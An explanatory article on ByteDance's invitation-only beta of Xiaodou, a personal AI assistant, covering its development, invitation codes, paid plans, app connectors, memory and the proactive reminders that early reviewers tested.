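# Xiaodou, ByteDance's personal AI assistant, and its invitation-only beta

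## What Xiaodou is and how ByteDance came to build it

On 24 November 2026, the Doubao team at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company that created TikTok, opened an invitation-only beta of Xiaodou (小豆, "little bean"), a personal AI assistant. Xiaodou is a phone app separate from Doubao, the company's main AI chatbot. The team described it as an exploratory personal-agent product and said its features would gradually reach the main Doubao app, according to 李 (2026) in *豆包AI个人助理“小豆”开启邀请制公测*, a National Business Daily report. ByteDance gave no timetable for adding the features to Doubao or for opening Xiaodou to everyone. TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) treats the separate app as a way to test features before they reach Doubao's much larger audience.

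ByteDance says Xiaodou does three things beyond answering questions and searching. It remembers facts and preferences from one conversation to the next, carries out tasks, and offers proactive service, meaning that it sends messages or takes actions without a request at that moment. A user who links Douyin, Feishu, a calendar or health data can expect warnings about a price drop, an expiring voucher or two clashing appointments. 凤凰网's *豆包推出独立AI个人助理“小豆”* (2026), a launch-day report from the news portal Phoenix, lists six official uses: looking things up, schedules and to-do lists, local services, shopping and after-sales problems, health reminders, and office work. The iPhone version appeared in Apple's App Store the day before launch under the developer name Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology. Users need an invitation code, and paid plans cost up to 500 yuan a month.

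### The company's other apps

Doubao is the largest AI app of its kind in China. QuestMobile, a firm that measures app use, counted 419 million monthly users in September 2026, against 158 million for Alibaba's Qianwen and 123 million for DeepSeek, as 杨 reported in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026). Since QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of the year, reported in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), Doubao had grown from 382 million users, while Qianwen had fallen from 167 million and DeepSeek from 130 million.

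Doubao's average user, however, was spending less time with it. In September, the average user opened the app 72 times, 6.1% less often than in June, and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 7.8%, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Both figures rose for DeepSeek, whose average user now spent slightly more time in the app than Doubao's did. QuestMobile concluded that competition had shifted from gaining users to getting them to return often. An assistant that sends reminders gives people more occasions to open an app. That is a plausible motive for building one, though ByteDance has not given it as a reason.

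Two other ByteDance products matter to Xiaodou because of the information they hold. Douyin is the company's short-video app in China, which also sells goods and local services such as restaurant vouchers. It had 1.029 billion monthly users in QuestMobile's half-year ranking. Feishu is a workplace suite of documents, tables, chat and calendars. Phoenix (凤凰网)'s *能刷抖音、替人给商家打电话，字节小豆深度实测* (2026), a test published the day after the launch, argues that each app covers a different side of a person. Conversations with Doubao contain preferences and half-formed ideas, Feishu holds meeting notes and the state of projects, and Douyin records what someone watches and buys. Xiaodou is ByteDance's attempt to combine this information, with the user's permission. The reviewer thought the variety of information was a more interesting advantage than the number of users.

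### How a personal agent differs from a chatbot

A personal agent is an AI system that answers questions but also remembers one user, follows that user's affairs over time and acts on them. Xiaodou differs from Doubao in how long it keeps track of a matter and whether the user has to bring it up. Doubao can also act for users. TechNode's *Bytedance’s Doubao expands into ride-hailing with in-app taxi beta test* (2026) reports that by June 2026 ByteDance had already added shopping and group-buying to Doubao and was testing ride-hailing there.

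With a chatbot, a cat owner has to notice each month that the bag of food is nearly empty, open the app and ask what to buy. The chatbot returns some brands and prices, and perhaps helps with the purchase. In ByteDance's demonstration video, summarised in 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026), Xiaodou starts the process itself. It estimates how much food is left from daily use and its record of when the user opened the bag, then asks whether to buy more. Once the user agrees, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month. The video is advertising, so it shows how ByteDance intends Xiaodou to work but isn't evidence of how reliably it does.

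The second version of the errand requires much more of the software. When a user asks a question, a chatbot can use it to decide what to look up. Without a question, as the Phoenix reviewer pointed out, the assistant has to work out which of the many things in the user's records are worth interrupting them for. It can fail by staying silent or by raising something that no longer matters.

Ordinary reminders avoid this problem by doing very little. An alarm can remind someone to check whether concert tickets are on sale, while a personal agent can keep checking and send a message when the organiser announces a date. This example comes from *实测小豆* (2026), a first-day test by the technology site Ifanr (爱范儿).

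Recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or product in a feed, also build a picture of each user, and ByteDance has long experience with them. 爱范儿's essay *豆包加入个人助理之战，未来每个 AI 都想更「懂你」* (2026) argues that such systems collect traces of behaviour but miss the reasons behind it. Someone who watches food videos late at night for three days running will probably get offers for late-night meals, but may be on a diet and watching instead of eating. In conversation, people give their reasons, for example that they want to change jobs and are afraid of a gap in income. The essay cites a workshop report from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab predicting that such lasting personal background will become scarcer and more valuable than a model's reasoning ability.

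The argument reasonably explains why companies want such products, but it doesn't show whether people will find them useful. According to the same essay, users fight for invitation codes to new personal agents, connect all their apps, and then wonder what the agents are for. Another drawback mentioned in the essay is that the better an assistant fits a person, the harder it becomes to leave.

### From the phone assistant to Xiaodou

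Xiaodou's earliest public forerunner is the Doubao Phone Assistant, which ByteDance builds into certain phones, where it can operate other apps on the screen. A technology preview came out in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype that ByteDance developed with the phone maker ZTE. ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, and ZTE's Nubia brand scheduled the launch of a phone carrying it, the NaviX Ultra, for two days later. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, is based on ByteDance's statement about the consumer version on Doubao's WeChat account.

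Several features of the September version resemble what Xiaodou would offer two months later. ByteDance said it had improved the assistant's memory and its handling of tasks. A user could ask for a car to the office, and the assistant would confirm the usual address, choose a type of vehicle and start the order. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) adds that the assistant could answer questions about what was on the screen and search the phone's photos, messages and notes. The function that had drawn the most attention in the preview was still in beta. It operates other apps through simulated taps, so it can complete tasks that involve several steps or more than one app. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that the assistant enhanced existing smartphones and would not reshape the industry.

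The public record of what happened inside the company between the two phone releases consists of leaks. Late in September, the news site Sina Tech quoted an unnamed person who said that the Doubao team had begun testing a personal assistant internally in April under the code name Spell. The phone assistant team led the work, and ByteDance kept quiet about it partly because of the upcoming phone. 卜 relays this account in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测* and also discusses Doubao Work, an agent for office use that ByteDance had released on 25 August.

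Meta had launched a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, before the leak. Sina Tech's source said that interest in Muse and similar products abroad had led ByteDance to speed up, and that the Spell team and the team behind Doubao's chat functions would finish the product together. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported this on 29 September in *豆包手机助手之后，字节被曝将推出个人助理产品* (2026). It also repeated a claim by another outlet, Dachang Ribao (大厂日爆), that the Doubao product teams had spent the Mid-Autumn holiday quickly rebuilding a product to match Muse, with orders to have a trial version ready for internal testing by 30 September.

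That deadline is the least certain part of the story, because only one outlet reported it and ByteDance has not confirmed it. There is better evidence that ByteDance was hurrying. The business magazine Caixin, citing its own contacts inside the company, reported that ByteDance had stepped up the work before the National Day holiday at the start of October. Caixin's account, which Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised on 11 October in *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026), also agrees with Sina Tech's on the April start, the code name and the two teams. Caixin's contacts may include Sina Tech's source, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

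The name became public on 30 September. IT之家's *消息称豆包AI个人助手产品叫作“小豆”，计划推出独立App* (2026) relayed a report by Dujia (读佳), another outlet, that ByteDance would call the product Xiaodou, had settled on the name over the summer, and planned a standalone app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) treated the name as tentative, and IT之家 and TechNode both warned that details could change. The launch confirmed the name and the separate app, but not when ByteDance chose the name.

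In the next leak, people familiar with an internal meeting told Bloomberg that ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, had promised the company's AI staff an assistant similar to Muse within weeks. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026) relayed their account on 12 November. Zhang also reportedly estimated that ByteDance would need until 2029 or 2030 to reach the level of OpenAI and Anthropic. The beta opened twelve days after the TechNode article.

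ByteDance was probably already working on an assistant like Xiaodou when Muse came out, and Muse probably changed the pace of the work and perhaps the shape of the product. This fits both the leaks and the public history of the phone assistant. If the April start is true, the work began five months before Muse's release. 财新网's *字节跳动推出个人AI智能体“小豆”* (2026), Caixin's report on the launch, dates the enthusiasm for personal agents from that release, and the public beta followed eleven weeks later, so Xiaodou could still be an answer to Muse if the leaks are wrong. In the launch reports, ByteDance describes only what Xiaodou does and where its features will go, and does not mention Spell or a September deadline.

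### The four tabs

Muse's influence is easiest to see in the layout. The Phoenix reviewer found Xiaodou's design very close to that of Meta's app, but thought anyone used to Doubao could start using Xiaodou right away. Four tabs run along the bottom of the screen, and Ifanr lists their names in its first-day test.

- **Chat** is the ordinary conversation screen, where the user asks questions and hands over jobs. The familiar Doubao character sits at the top, and its animation changes with the task in progress, as 科技狐's *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026) shows.
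- **"Guess what you want"** (猜你想要) holds suggestions that the user did not ask for, such as news, courses or things to do at the weekend. Buttons under the cards let the user take a suggestion further.
- **"Help you follow up"** (帮你跟进) lists continuing tasks, among them price watches and regular reports, and sorts them into running, paused and finished.
- **"About you"** (关于你) displays a summary of the app's memory of the user. The same page manages connectors, the links through which Xiaodou can, with the user's authorisation, read or act in another app or data source.

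## Getting into the beta and what it costs

Anyone with a suitable phone can download Xiaodou, but only people with an invitation code can use it. ByteDance's announcement, the App Store page and the first reviewers describe the terms as they stood between 24 and 28 November 2026. ByteDance may have changed them since.

### From download to first use

A new user goes through four steps.

1. Install the app. Users can find it by searching for 小豆 in Apple's App Store or the Android app stores, according to Phoenix's launch report. The developer name in Apple's store, 北京春田知韵科技有限公司 (Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology), mentions neither ByteDance nor Doubao, so it is worth knowing for anyone who wants to avoid an imitation.
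2. Enter an invitation code. ByteDance is offering only a limited number of places in the early part of the beta, as 紫牛新闻 reported.
3. Log in. The Ifanr reviewer used an existing Doubao account. This linked the account's data to Xiaodou, which therefore started with a fairly detailed picture of the reviewer's work.
4. Connect other apps. The choice depends on the phone and on the permissions the user gives. Some tasks work without this step. The Ifanr reviewer set up a plan for better sleep with no health app or fitness band connected, and Xiaodou suggested a short verbal report each day instead.

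Xiaodou would presumably start with almost no memory of someone who has never used Doubao. It is unclear whether they must open a Doubao account first. 科技狐 mentions that invited friends register an account, but not which kind.

Each new user receives some free credits, which pay for using the assistant, and may get more by inviting friends. Launch-day reports from Phoenix and 紫牛新闻 present this bonus as a fixed reward, while one from the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报), *豆包旗下AI个人助理小豆开启公测* (2026), says only that users have a chance of getting more. None of the three gives an amount.

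### Which phones it runs on

The beta is almost certainly open to both iPhone and Android users. Phoenix's report names both the Apple and Android stores, and 科技狐 lists apps for both systems four days later. One launch-day brief, DoNews's *豆包AI个人助理“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026), published 40 minutes before Phoenix's report, limits the beta to iPhones, but according to a notice under the text, an AI model wrote it and it is for reference only.

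Xiaodou had no version for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, by 28 November. According to 科技狐, owners of HarmonyOS phones could use it only through Zhuoyitong (卓易通), a tool for running Android apps on HarmonyOS. Xiaodou relies on a phone's calendar, messages and location, and it may not be able to reach all of them through Zhuoyitong. 科技狐 did not test whether it can.

### How one code per user limits growth

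The codes are scarce because each user gets only one to pass on, and the friend who registers with it gets one too. 科技狐 calls this rule "one person, one invitation" (一人一邀). The launch-day reports mention codes and limited places but not this rule, so the evidence for it is one reviewer's account.

Suppose that ByteDance admits 10,000 people directly. That figure is only an illustration, since ByteDance has not announced how many codes it handed out. In each round, everyone who joined in the previous round invites as many friends as the rule allows. If each user has *k* codes and every code leads to a new user, the total after *n* rounds is

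10,000 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ).

If each user gets one code, each round adds 10,000 people, and the total after ten rounds is 110,000. If each user gets two, each round is twice as large as the one before, and the total is 10,000 × 2,047, or about 20.5 million.

| Rounds of invitations | One code each, all used | One code each, 80% used | Two codes each, all used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
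| 5 | 60,000 | about 36,900 | 630,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | about 45,700 | 20,470,000 |

The middle column is probably more realistic, because some people never pass on their code and some of their friends never install the app. If a fifth of the codes go unused, each round is a fifth smaller than the last, and the total approaches 50,000 but never passes it.

Under this rule, each sign-up uses one code and creates one, so the number of unused codes can't grow by itself. Popularity mostly means that more people compete for the same codes, whereas it normally helps an app spread faster. ByteDance can control the size of the beta through the number of codes it gives out directly. Even with 110,000 people, the beta would have about one user for every 3,800 of Doubao's monthly users.

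The rule may also limit each user to one bonus for inviting friends, if the bonus depends on a friend joining with the user's own code.

### The trade in codes

The 科技狐 reviewer struggled to get a code. According to the review, one person had built a website that monitors for available codes, and others were reselling theirs. The review gives no prices and doesn't estimate how many codes were resold. Resale shouldn't slow the beta's growth, since a sold code still admits one person, and it may get codes used that would otherwise have been wasted. A buyer also receives a new code after registering and can sell that one too.

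People were already selling access to AI products on Chinese second-hand sites before Xiaodou launched. In October, a month before the launch, *花1.2元“无限薅豆包会员”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻, looked at cheap offers for Doubao and other assistants. Its reporter paid 1.2 yuan for instructions advertised as giving unlimited free trials of Doubao membership. The instructions included a supposed secret command, which did nothing, and the rest of the method was to sign up repeatedly with different phones and accounts. Doubao's staff said that subscriptions are available only through official channels.

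The reporter also paid 4.7 yuan to rent an account on Kimi, a rival chatbot, for ten minutes. The link led to the seller's own web page instead of Kimi's site. Li Tiejun, a security expert interviewed for the report, warned that sellers who run such pages can collect what users type and sell it.

Buying a Xiaodou code is less risky than renting an account. A buyer who enters the code in the official app and logs in with their own account can lose the purchase price if the code is fake or already used, but the code shouldn't give the seller access to the buyer's data. Renting a Xiaodou account would be much riskier than renting a chatbot account, because the user might connect a calendar, text messages or work documents to it.

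### The paid plans

Apple's store page lists a free plan and three paid ones, according to Phoenix's launch report. The last two columns below compare a year's subscription with twelve monthly payments.

| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Twelve monthly payments | Saving with the annual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (标准) | 68 yuan | 688 yuan | 816 yuan | 128 yuan (15.7%) |
| Enhanced (加强) | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan | 2,400 yuan | 352 yuan (14.7%) |
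| Premium (高级) | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan | 6,000 yuan | 912 yuan (15.2%) |

On every plan, the annual price is slightly more than ten monthly payments, so a subscriber who leaves within ten months would save money by paying monthly. Leaving that early is a real possibility because Xiaodou is experimental and ByteDance plans to put its features into another app. Nothing in the launch reports suggests that a paying customer can join without a code.

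ByteDance seems to have copied Xiaodou's price list from Doubao. *500元一个月的豆包专业版贵不贵？* (董, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 Doubao introduced three paid plans with the same names and monthly prices. Doubao's top plan also costs 5,088 yuan a year. Doubao's free version remained, and ByteDance said the change would not affect its everyday use.

The benefits of paying for Doubao are much clearer. The National Business Daily tested the paid version in June for *实测豆包专业版* (2026). The three plans differ mainly in their usage limits for office tasks, an "expert" mode, and image and video generation. For office tasks, all subscribers get the Doubao 2.1 Pro model, while free users get 2.1 Turbo. Subscribers can also schedule more tasks and give the model more material at once. Even so, the newspaper concluded that the free and paid versions each had strengths and weaknesses.

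Phoenix's report gives Xiaodou's prices but doesn't list the benefits. The matching prices might mean that one subscription covers both apps, or only that ByteDance reused Doubao's prices. If the subscriptions are separate, someone with the top plan in both apps would pay 1,000 yuan a month.

### What the credits buy

The launch reports don't give the size of the free allowance, the number of credits in each paid plan or the cost of any task. They also don't state whether free credits renew each month or what happens to a task in progress when they run out.

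The early tests show what people asked Xiaodou to do, but not how many credits the tasks used. The Phoenix reviewer, for example, had it collect recently watched or saved Douyin videos in a Feishu table and summarise a set of research documents. This took a little over ten minutes and produced a table with 24 entries and a summary file.

The nearest available comparison is ByteDance's office agent, Doubao Work, which also runs on credits. In *AI做PPT、搭网页居然都免费？* (2026), the technology site Lei Keji (雷科技) describes using it and similar products, including Tencent's WorkBuddy. It found that free credits were often far too few, and that asking for several rounds of changes could multiply the number of credits a task used.

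An agent can use a lot of computing power on a seemingly simple request. *当大伙都在为token发愁时，豆包工作快把花费干成0元了？* (2026), an article by 差评, another technology outlet, explains that an agent repeatedly calls tools and reads files, and has to process the accumulated material again at each step. A task that starts with a few thousand tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, can reach several hundred thousand.

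The price in credits also depends on the model. Shortly before Xiaodou's launch, Doubao Work cut the rate for two cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Doubao 2.1 Lite, to 0.01, so a job that would use 100 credits at the full rate now uses one, according to 差评. Some small jobs were free. 雷科技 was charged nothing when it used the DeepSeek model to compare six phones from a set of reviews and then revise the comparison. Because similar work in Doubao Work can cost anywhere from nothing to more than the free allowance, it is hard to guess how long Xiaodou's credits will last, even if both apps use the same system, which ByteDance has not confirmed.

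Charges for Xiaodou's proactive service could be much harder to foresee than those for an office agent. A user who asks for a report knows that the request may cost something, but gets no such warning of background work. Soon after the Phoenix reviewer connected Feishu, Xiaodou sent a reminder about an old project. When asked why, it replied that it had run a routine check of recent files in the background. A price watch also has to keep checking until the price falls. If ByteDance charges for each check, credits could run down while the app is closed. 紫牛新闻 reported that users can pause reminders and monitoring tasks. This would help with tasks they set up themselves, but would not necessarily stop checks that Xiaodou starts on its own.

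### When the features reach Doubao

ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's features into Doubao gradually, so most people will probably first use them there. Beijing Business Today lists the features due to move, including support for long-term goals, but does not say in what order.

TechNode noted that the launch announcement gave no date for the move or for opening Xiaodou to everyone. The beta still required a code on 28 November, when 科技狐 published its review.

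Doubao's paid plans are a rough precedent for how ByteDance introduces a large change. According to 董, the App Store page first mentioned payment in early May. ByteDance tested the paid version with some users, then launched it on 24 June, about seven weeks after that first mention. Personal-agent features could easily take longer, since they need access to other accounts and may run all day for each user.

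ByteDance will also have to decide who pays for these features. Doubao has hundreds of millions of users, many of them used to a free chatbot, and running continuous background checks for all of them could be expensive. The company could reserve the features for subscribers or give everyone a small usage allowance. It has not announced its choice, or whether the separate Xiaodou app and its subscriptions will continue after the move.

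## What Xiaodou knows about its user

Xiaodou draws on its memory, which holds facts and preferences from the user's earlier conversations, and on its connectors, which supply current data from other apps and the phone. The errand in ByteDance's cat food demonstration needs little more than memory, but a warning about clashing appointments needs the calendar, because few people would tell an assistant about every change to their plans.

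Many suggestions need both. For example, Xiaodou can learn from a calendar that four friends are coming to dinner on Friday, but it needs memory to know that one of them is vegetarian.

### Memory and how to correct it

ByteDance advertises a "dedicated memory" (专属记忆) as a feature of the beta, according to Beijing Business Today. The launch reports don't explain how Xiaodou decides what to store, but users can see some of the result on the "About you" page, which summarizes things like what they usually ask for and which subjects they follow. 科技狐 suspected that the suggestions in the "Guess what you want" tab depend on these entries, which seems likely.

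The Ifanr reviewer opened this page first and felt as if they were reading their own career file. According to the summary, the reviewer wrote commercial copy, tested AI products and liked to have AI generate single-file programs. It also included recent experiments with retro-style animations and with Verlet integration, a method of calculating movement that the reviewer was using to simulate cloth.

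When a user logs in with an existing Doubao account, as this reviewer did, Xiaodou's early memory is largely a summary of their past conversations with Doubao. ITBear's *小豆开启邀请制公测* (2026), a commentary based on other people's tests, presents this as a way around a common problem with personal assistants. Earlier products often asked for access to a person's mailbox, calendar and contacts, then needed time to learn their habits before they became useful.

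Old conversations are less reliable than asking people about themselves, though, because someone may have asked Doubao about a parent's illness, a child's homework or a colleague's spreadsheet. Ifanr found that parts of the summary didn't match its reviewer's job. Ifanr didn't specify the errors or their cause, but a journalist who tests AI products types many requests unrelated to their own needs, which may have misled Xiaodou.

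Users can correct an entry by telling Xiaodou in ordinary language what is wrong, for example, "I review software, I don't write advertisements for a living." They can add or change preferences the same way. This is easier than searching through settings, but it works only for errors they notice.

It is also unclear how long a correction lasts, since Ifanr describes the feature but does not report checking later whether a correction held. The old Doubao conversations presumably still exist, so Xiaodou could draw the same wrong conclusion from them again unless it gives the correction priority. The launch reports also do not cover whether a change made in Xiaodou changes what Doubao remembers.

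### What each connector adds

Ifanr points out that most of a person's work and life happens outside a chat window, and connectors are meant to cover some of that. Ifanr and 科技狐 found almost the same basic set of connectors. The table gives a use for each one, but the uses for contacts, call records, location and the cloud drive are only illustrations, because no tester described any.

| Connector | What it can reveal | Example of use | Basis for the example |
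|---|---|---|---|
| Feishu | Documents, tables, meetings, to-do items and messages | Summarising a set of research documents | Phoenix's test |
| Douyin | Videos the user watches or saves, and the user's own posts | Suggesting topics for the user's next video | Phoenix's test |
| Calendar | Appointments and free time | Warning that two appointments clash | ByteDance's description |
| Contacts | Names and numbers of people the user knows | Working out which "Li" the user means | Illustration |
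| Call records | Whom the user phoned, and missed calls | Suggesting that the user return a call | Illustration |
| Text messages | Delivery notices, bookings and private messages | Noticing a parcel that the user forgot to collect | 科技狐's test |
| Location | Where the user is | Limiting a restaurant search to the area | Illustration |
| Health data | Sleep and exercise | Charting a week's exercise | 科技狐's test |
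| Baidu's cloud drive | Files the user has stored there | Finding an old document | Illustration |

The Phoenix reviewer got some idea of how the Feishu connector works by asking Xiaodou about a message it had sent. Xiaodou answered that it had found a relevant document and table during a routine check of recent files, and had based the message on the status of each item in them. It also displayed what it called its commands to Feishu's command-line interface, which is used to operate software by typing instructions. If this is accurate, Xiaodou requests data from Feishu directly, without having to read it off a screen. An AI system can be wrong about how it works, but Xiaodou had clearly read the files, since the reviewer had never mentioned the project to it.

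A connector can also provide useful information that the user wouldn't think of as personal data. The reviewer 科技狐, for example, had worked late and missed the collection time for a parcel, and the only information about it that Xiaodou needed was in an ordinary text message.

Neither tester lists e-mail among Xiaodou's basic connectors, although many Western assistants rely heavily on it. ITBear argues that personal information in China is spread over short-video, shopping, local-service and workplace apps, so a Chinese assistant can't learn about someone mainly through e-mail. This makes the range of connectors especially important for Xiaodou.

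The data a user can connect depends partly on the phone. Ifanr notes that the Feishu and health functions vary with the device and the permissions the user grants, and that Apple Health data is available only on devices that support it. Apple has long prevented ordinary iPhone apps from reading text messages and call records, so those two connectors may be limited to Android phones.

### Plugins for other companies' services

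Ifanr also found a longer list of plugins, add-ons that link Xiaodou to outside services:

- **Travel:** Amap's ride-hailing service (高德打车), the flight app 航班管家 and the rail app 高铁管家.
- **Office work:** the workplace apps WeCom (企业微信) and DingTalk (钉钉), Tencent Docs, and the note-taking service Notion.
- **Programming:** GitHub, where developers store and share code.
- **Finance:** data from Wind (万得), a Chinese financial information company.

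Several of these belong to ByteDance's main rivals. Alibaba owns Amap and DingTalk, while Tencent owns WeCom and Tencent Docs. Xiaodou therefore isn't confined to ByteDance's own products, but the plugins' names give little idea of what they can do. A workplace plugin might search years of messages or only send new ones. Ifanr doesn't describe using any of the plugins, but it concluded that both the breadth of the connections and the depth of the tasks needed improvement.

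Four days after Ifanr's test, the main third-party connection 科技狐's reviewer could see was Baidu's cloud drive, though other users had posted online about many more. The two reviewers may have seen different connections because they had different phones or app versions, or looked in different menus. Anyone who wants Xiaodou for a particular service should check that the service appears in their app before paying for a plan.

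### Gaps in ByteDance's own data

Xiaodou can't read everything that ByteDance's apps hold about a person. The Phoenix reviewer asked it about the video editor Jianying (剪映), the image and video generator Jimeng (即梦), the news app Toutiao (今日头条), the short-drama app Hongguo (红果短剧) and the fiction app Fanqie (番茄小说). Xiaodou replied that the reviewer's version had no connector for personal accounts on any of them. It could search for public information about the apps, but it couldn't open a user's viewing history, saved items, editing projects or finished work.

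This matters most to people who make videos, because Xiaodou may be able to see the videos they have published on Douyin, but their unfinished edits are in Jianying.

Even the Douyin connector leaves out important information. When the Phoenix reviewer asked Xiaodou to assess an account's 16 most recent videos, Xiaodou reported that the connection returned no view counts, so it judged the videos only by likes, saves, comments and shares.

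A ranking by likes can be badly wrong without view counts. Suppose one video gets 900 likes from 100,000 views and another gets 300 likes from 3,000 views. Only 0.9% of the first video's viewers liked it, compared with 10% of the second's. A creator who saw only the likes might imitate the first video, without knowing that the second appealed strongly to the few people who saw it.

The reviewer then asked how many viewers watched to the end, where viewers came from and how many became followers, and requested the full comments on competing accounts. Xiaodou's answers again contained many restrictions. The reviewer wanted a breakdown of a successful video's topic, opening, structure and audience response that could serve as a production plan. Xiaodou offered fairly light summaries and topic ideas, which the reviewer considered well short of professional analysis.

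In these tests, the Douyin connector gave Xiaodou much more information about what the reviewer watched than about how well the reviewer's own videos did. While recommending a competition for Douyin creators, Xiaodou said that the reviewer had watched more than 20 related videos and two tutorials on 22 and 23 November. It also noted that the reviewer's own account had published nothing for over seven weeks.

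### When the available data stands for the whole person

The main weakness of a profile like this is that it reflects whatever data is available. The Phoenix reviewer runs a Douyin account about careers as a sideline. When asked what else it could do for the reviewer, Xiaodou brought up the account several times and offered advice on job hunting, interviews and making videos about work. But the account didn't show what mattered most to the reviewer at the time.

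A public account supplies a clear subject, dated posts and numbers that software can compare. A person's main job may leave only scattered documents, and a decision made over lunch may leave no record. Unless Xiaodou allows for this difference, the best-documented activity will look like the most important one.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Connecting Feishu gave Xiaodou a fuller record of the reviewer's work, but that record included outdated documents from finished projects, research abandoned halfway and ideas the reviewer had dropped after a few days. One old document had already led to a mistaken reminder.

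Xiaodou can sometimes guess a user's interests from limited evidence. 科技狐's reviewer was astonished by its suggestions about add-ons for the driving game *Euro Truck Simulator 2*, having only occasionally come across the game on Douyin and normally followed news about it on Bilibili, another video site. But a reviewer is much more likely to remember one striking success than a dozen dull suggestions, so this example doesn't show how often Xiaodou guesses correctly.

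Conversations can mislead an assistant too, even though they often include people's reasons. Ifanr's essay on personal agents gives the example of someone working late who complains that they never want to do their job again. An assistant could store this as a career plan and start sending job advertisements, when the person was only venting. A correct memory can also become outdated, as when a user who saved hard for a home last year wants to spend freely on travel this year. Such errors can affect restaurant bookings, schedules and recommendations for months, whereas a bad search result affects only one search.

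When the Phoenix reviewer raised this worry, Xiaodou acknowledged that old records could cause outdated reminders, wrong assumptions and confusion between different versions of a conclusion. It advised the reviewer to mark projects as finished or abandoned and to clear out old memories regularly. The advice is sensible, but it gives the user a new chore. Xiaodou will probably work best for people who keep their records in order, though they may need an assistant least.

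The essay describes a better approach from the Stanford workshop report on personal context, which recommends labelling each memory with its source, date and reliability, and separating what the user said from what the model inferred. For the Phoenix reviewer, "publishes videos about careers" would be labelled as an observation from Douyin, where the last post was seven weeks old. "Careers are this person's main work" would be labelled as a guess, which Xiaodou could ask about before relying on it. The essay shows that ChatGPT already has a screen that explains why it recalled a memory and lets the user correct it. The Xiaodou testers describe no such screen, though the Phoenix reviewer got an explanation by asking.

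### What research finds about outdated memories

In *LongMemEval*, presented in 2025, Di Wu, Hongwei Wang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues tested assistants' memory with 500 questions whose answers were hidden in long histories of conversations with a user. Some questions tested whether the assistant used the latest version of a fact that the user had updated. Across all the questions, commercial assistants and models that can read long texts lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information over many conversations.

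Bowen Jiang, Zhuoqun Hao, Young-Min Cho and colleagues focused on changing preferences in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, also from 2025. They simulated more than 180 user histories, each with up to 60 conversations, in which the users' circumstances and tastes changed. Models then had to pick the reply that best suited the user at that point in the history. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, chose correctly in only about half of cases.

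A third 2025 study, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* by Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley, gave memory systems a long list of facts in which later entries directly contradicted earlier ones, with instructions to trust the later entry. When a question required combining several facts, every system scored below 10 out of 100.

Models have improved greatly since these three studies, and current ones would probably do much better. None of the studies tested Xiaodou, whose task is harder in one respect, because the tests always included the new information somewhere in the text. The Phoenix reviewer had finished a project without recording it in the document that Xiaodou read, so even a perfect memory of the document would not have helped. An assistant in that case has to notice that the document is old and ask whether the project is still going.

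## Unprompted reminders and suggestions

Xiaodou's message about the finished project arrived just after the Phoenix reviewer connected Feishu. It listed five high-priority images missing from a research project on AI video, along with original overseas posts still to be found, screenshots to download and old links to recheck. The reviewer was surprised that Xiaodou had found all this unasked.

### How the message came about

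The reviewer's account and Xiaodou's answers to follow-up questions give this sequence:

1. **Background check.** Connecting a company Feishu account set off a routine check that the reviewer had not requested.
2. **Reading.** Xiaodou looked through recent files in the Feishu cloud drive, found a document and a table about the project, and read the entries.
3. **Judgement.** It saw that some of the material was still unverified and treated this as work to be done.
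4. **Message.** It sent the list of missing items.
5. **The user's decision.** The reviewer could act on the list, ignore it or question it, and chose to ask where it came from.

The account of the check, the reading and the judgement comes from Xiaodou itself. It is weakest on the judgement, because Xiaodou said it used the status of each item but did not explain why it concluded that the project was active.

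Xiaodou got that judgement wrong. The reviewer pointed out that noticing five missing images is very different from knowing that the project still needs them. Checking file dates might not have helped, because by its own account Xiaodou was already looking at recent files, and a project can end the day after someone last edits its document.

The mistake did little damage because Xiaodou only sent a list. It would have been more annoying if Xiaodou had spent credits collecting the images or had asked a colleague for them.

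### Messages that helped

The parcel reminder was a better use of the same ability. It appeared the day after the missed collection, while 科技狐's reviewer was starting to write the article, and the parcel was still worth fetching. Delivery texts suit this kind of service because each concerns one object and usually gives a definite time. But Xiaodou also had to work out that the reviewer hadn't picked the parcel up, and the review doesn't explain how.

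The same reviewer woke one morning to advice from Xiaodou, which had detected a bad night's sleep in Apple Watch data. With one tap, the reviewer set a reminder to go to bed earlier that evening. The reviewer was delighted that Xiaodou had done this without being asked. The practical benefit was probably small, since people usually know when they have slept badly, but the tap saved setting the reminder by hand.

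Xiaodou did more work for the Douyin contest, an event for creators of educational videos called "Vibe知识大赏". It noticed that the Phoenix reviewer had been watching entries, and summarised the rules and the deadline. It then compared the likes and saves on the reviewer's own career videos with those on similar successful entries, and proposed two topics. Douyin's recommendation system would probably have shown the reviewer more such videos. The reviewer thought it much more useful to learn what the videos could be used for, though the article doesn't mention entering the contest.

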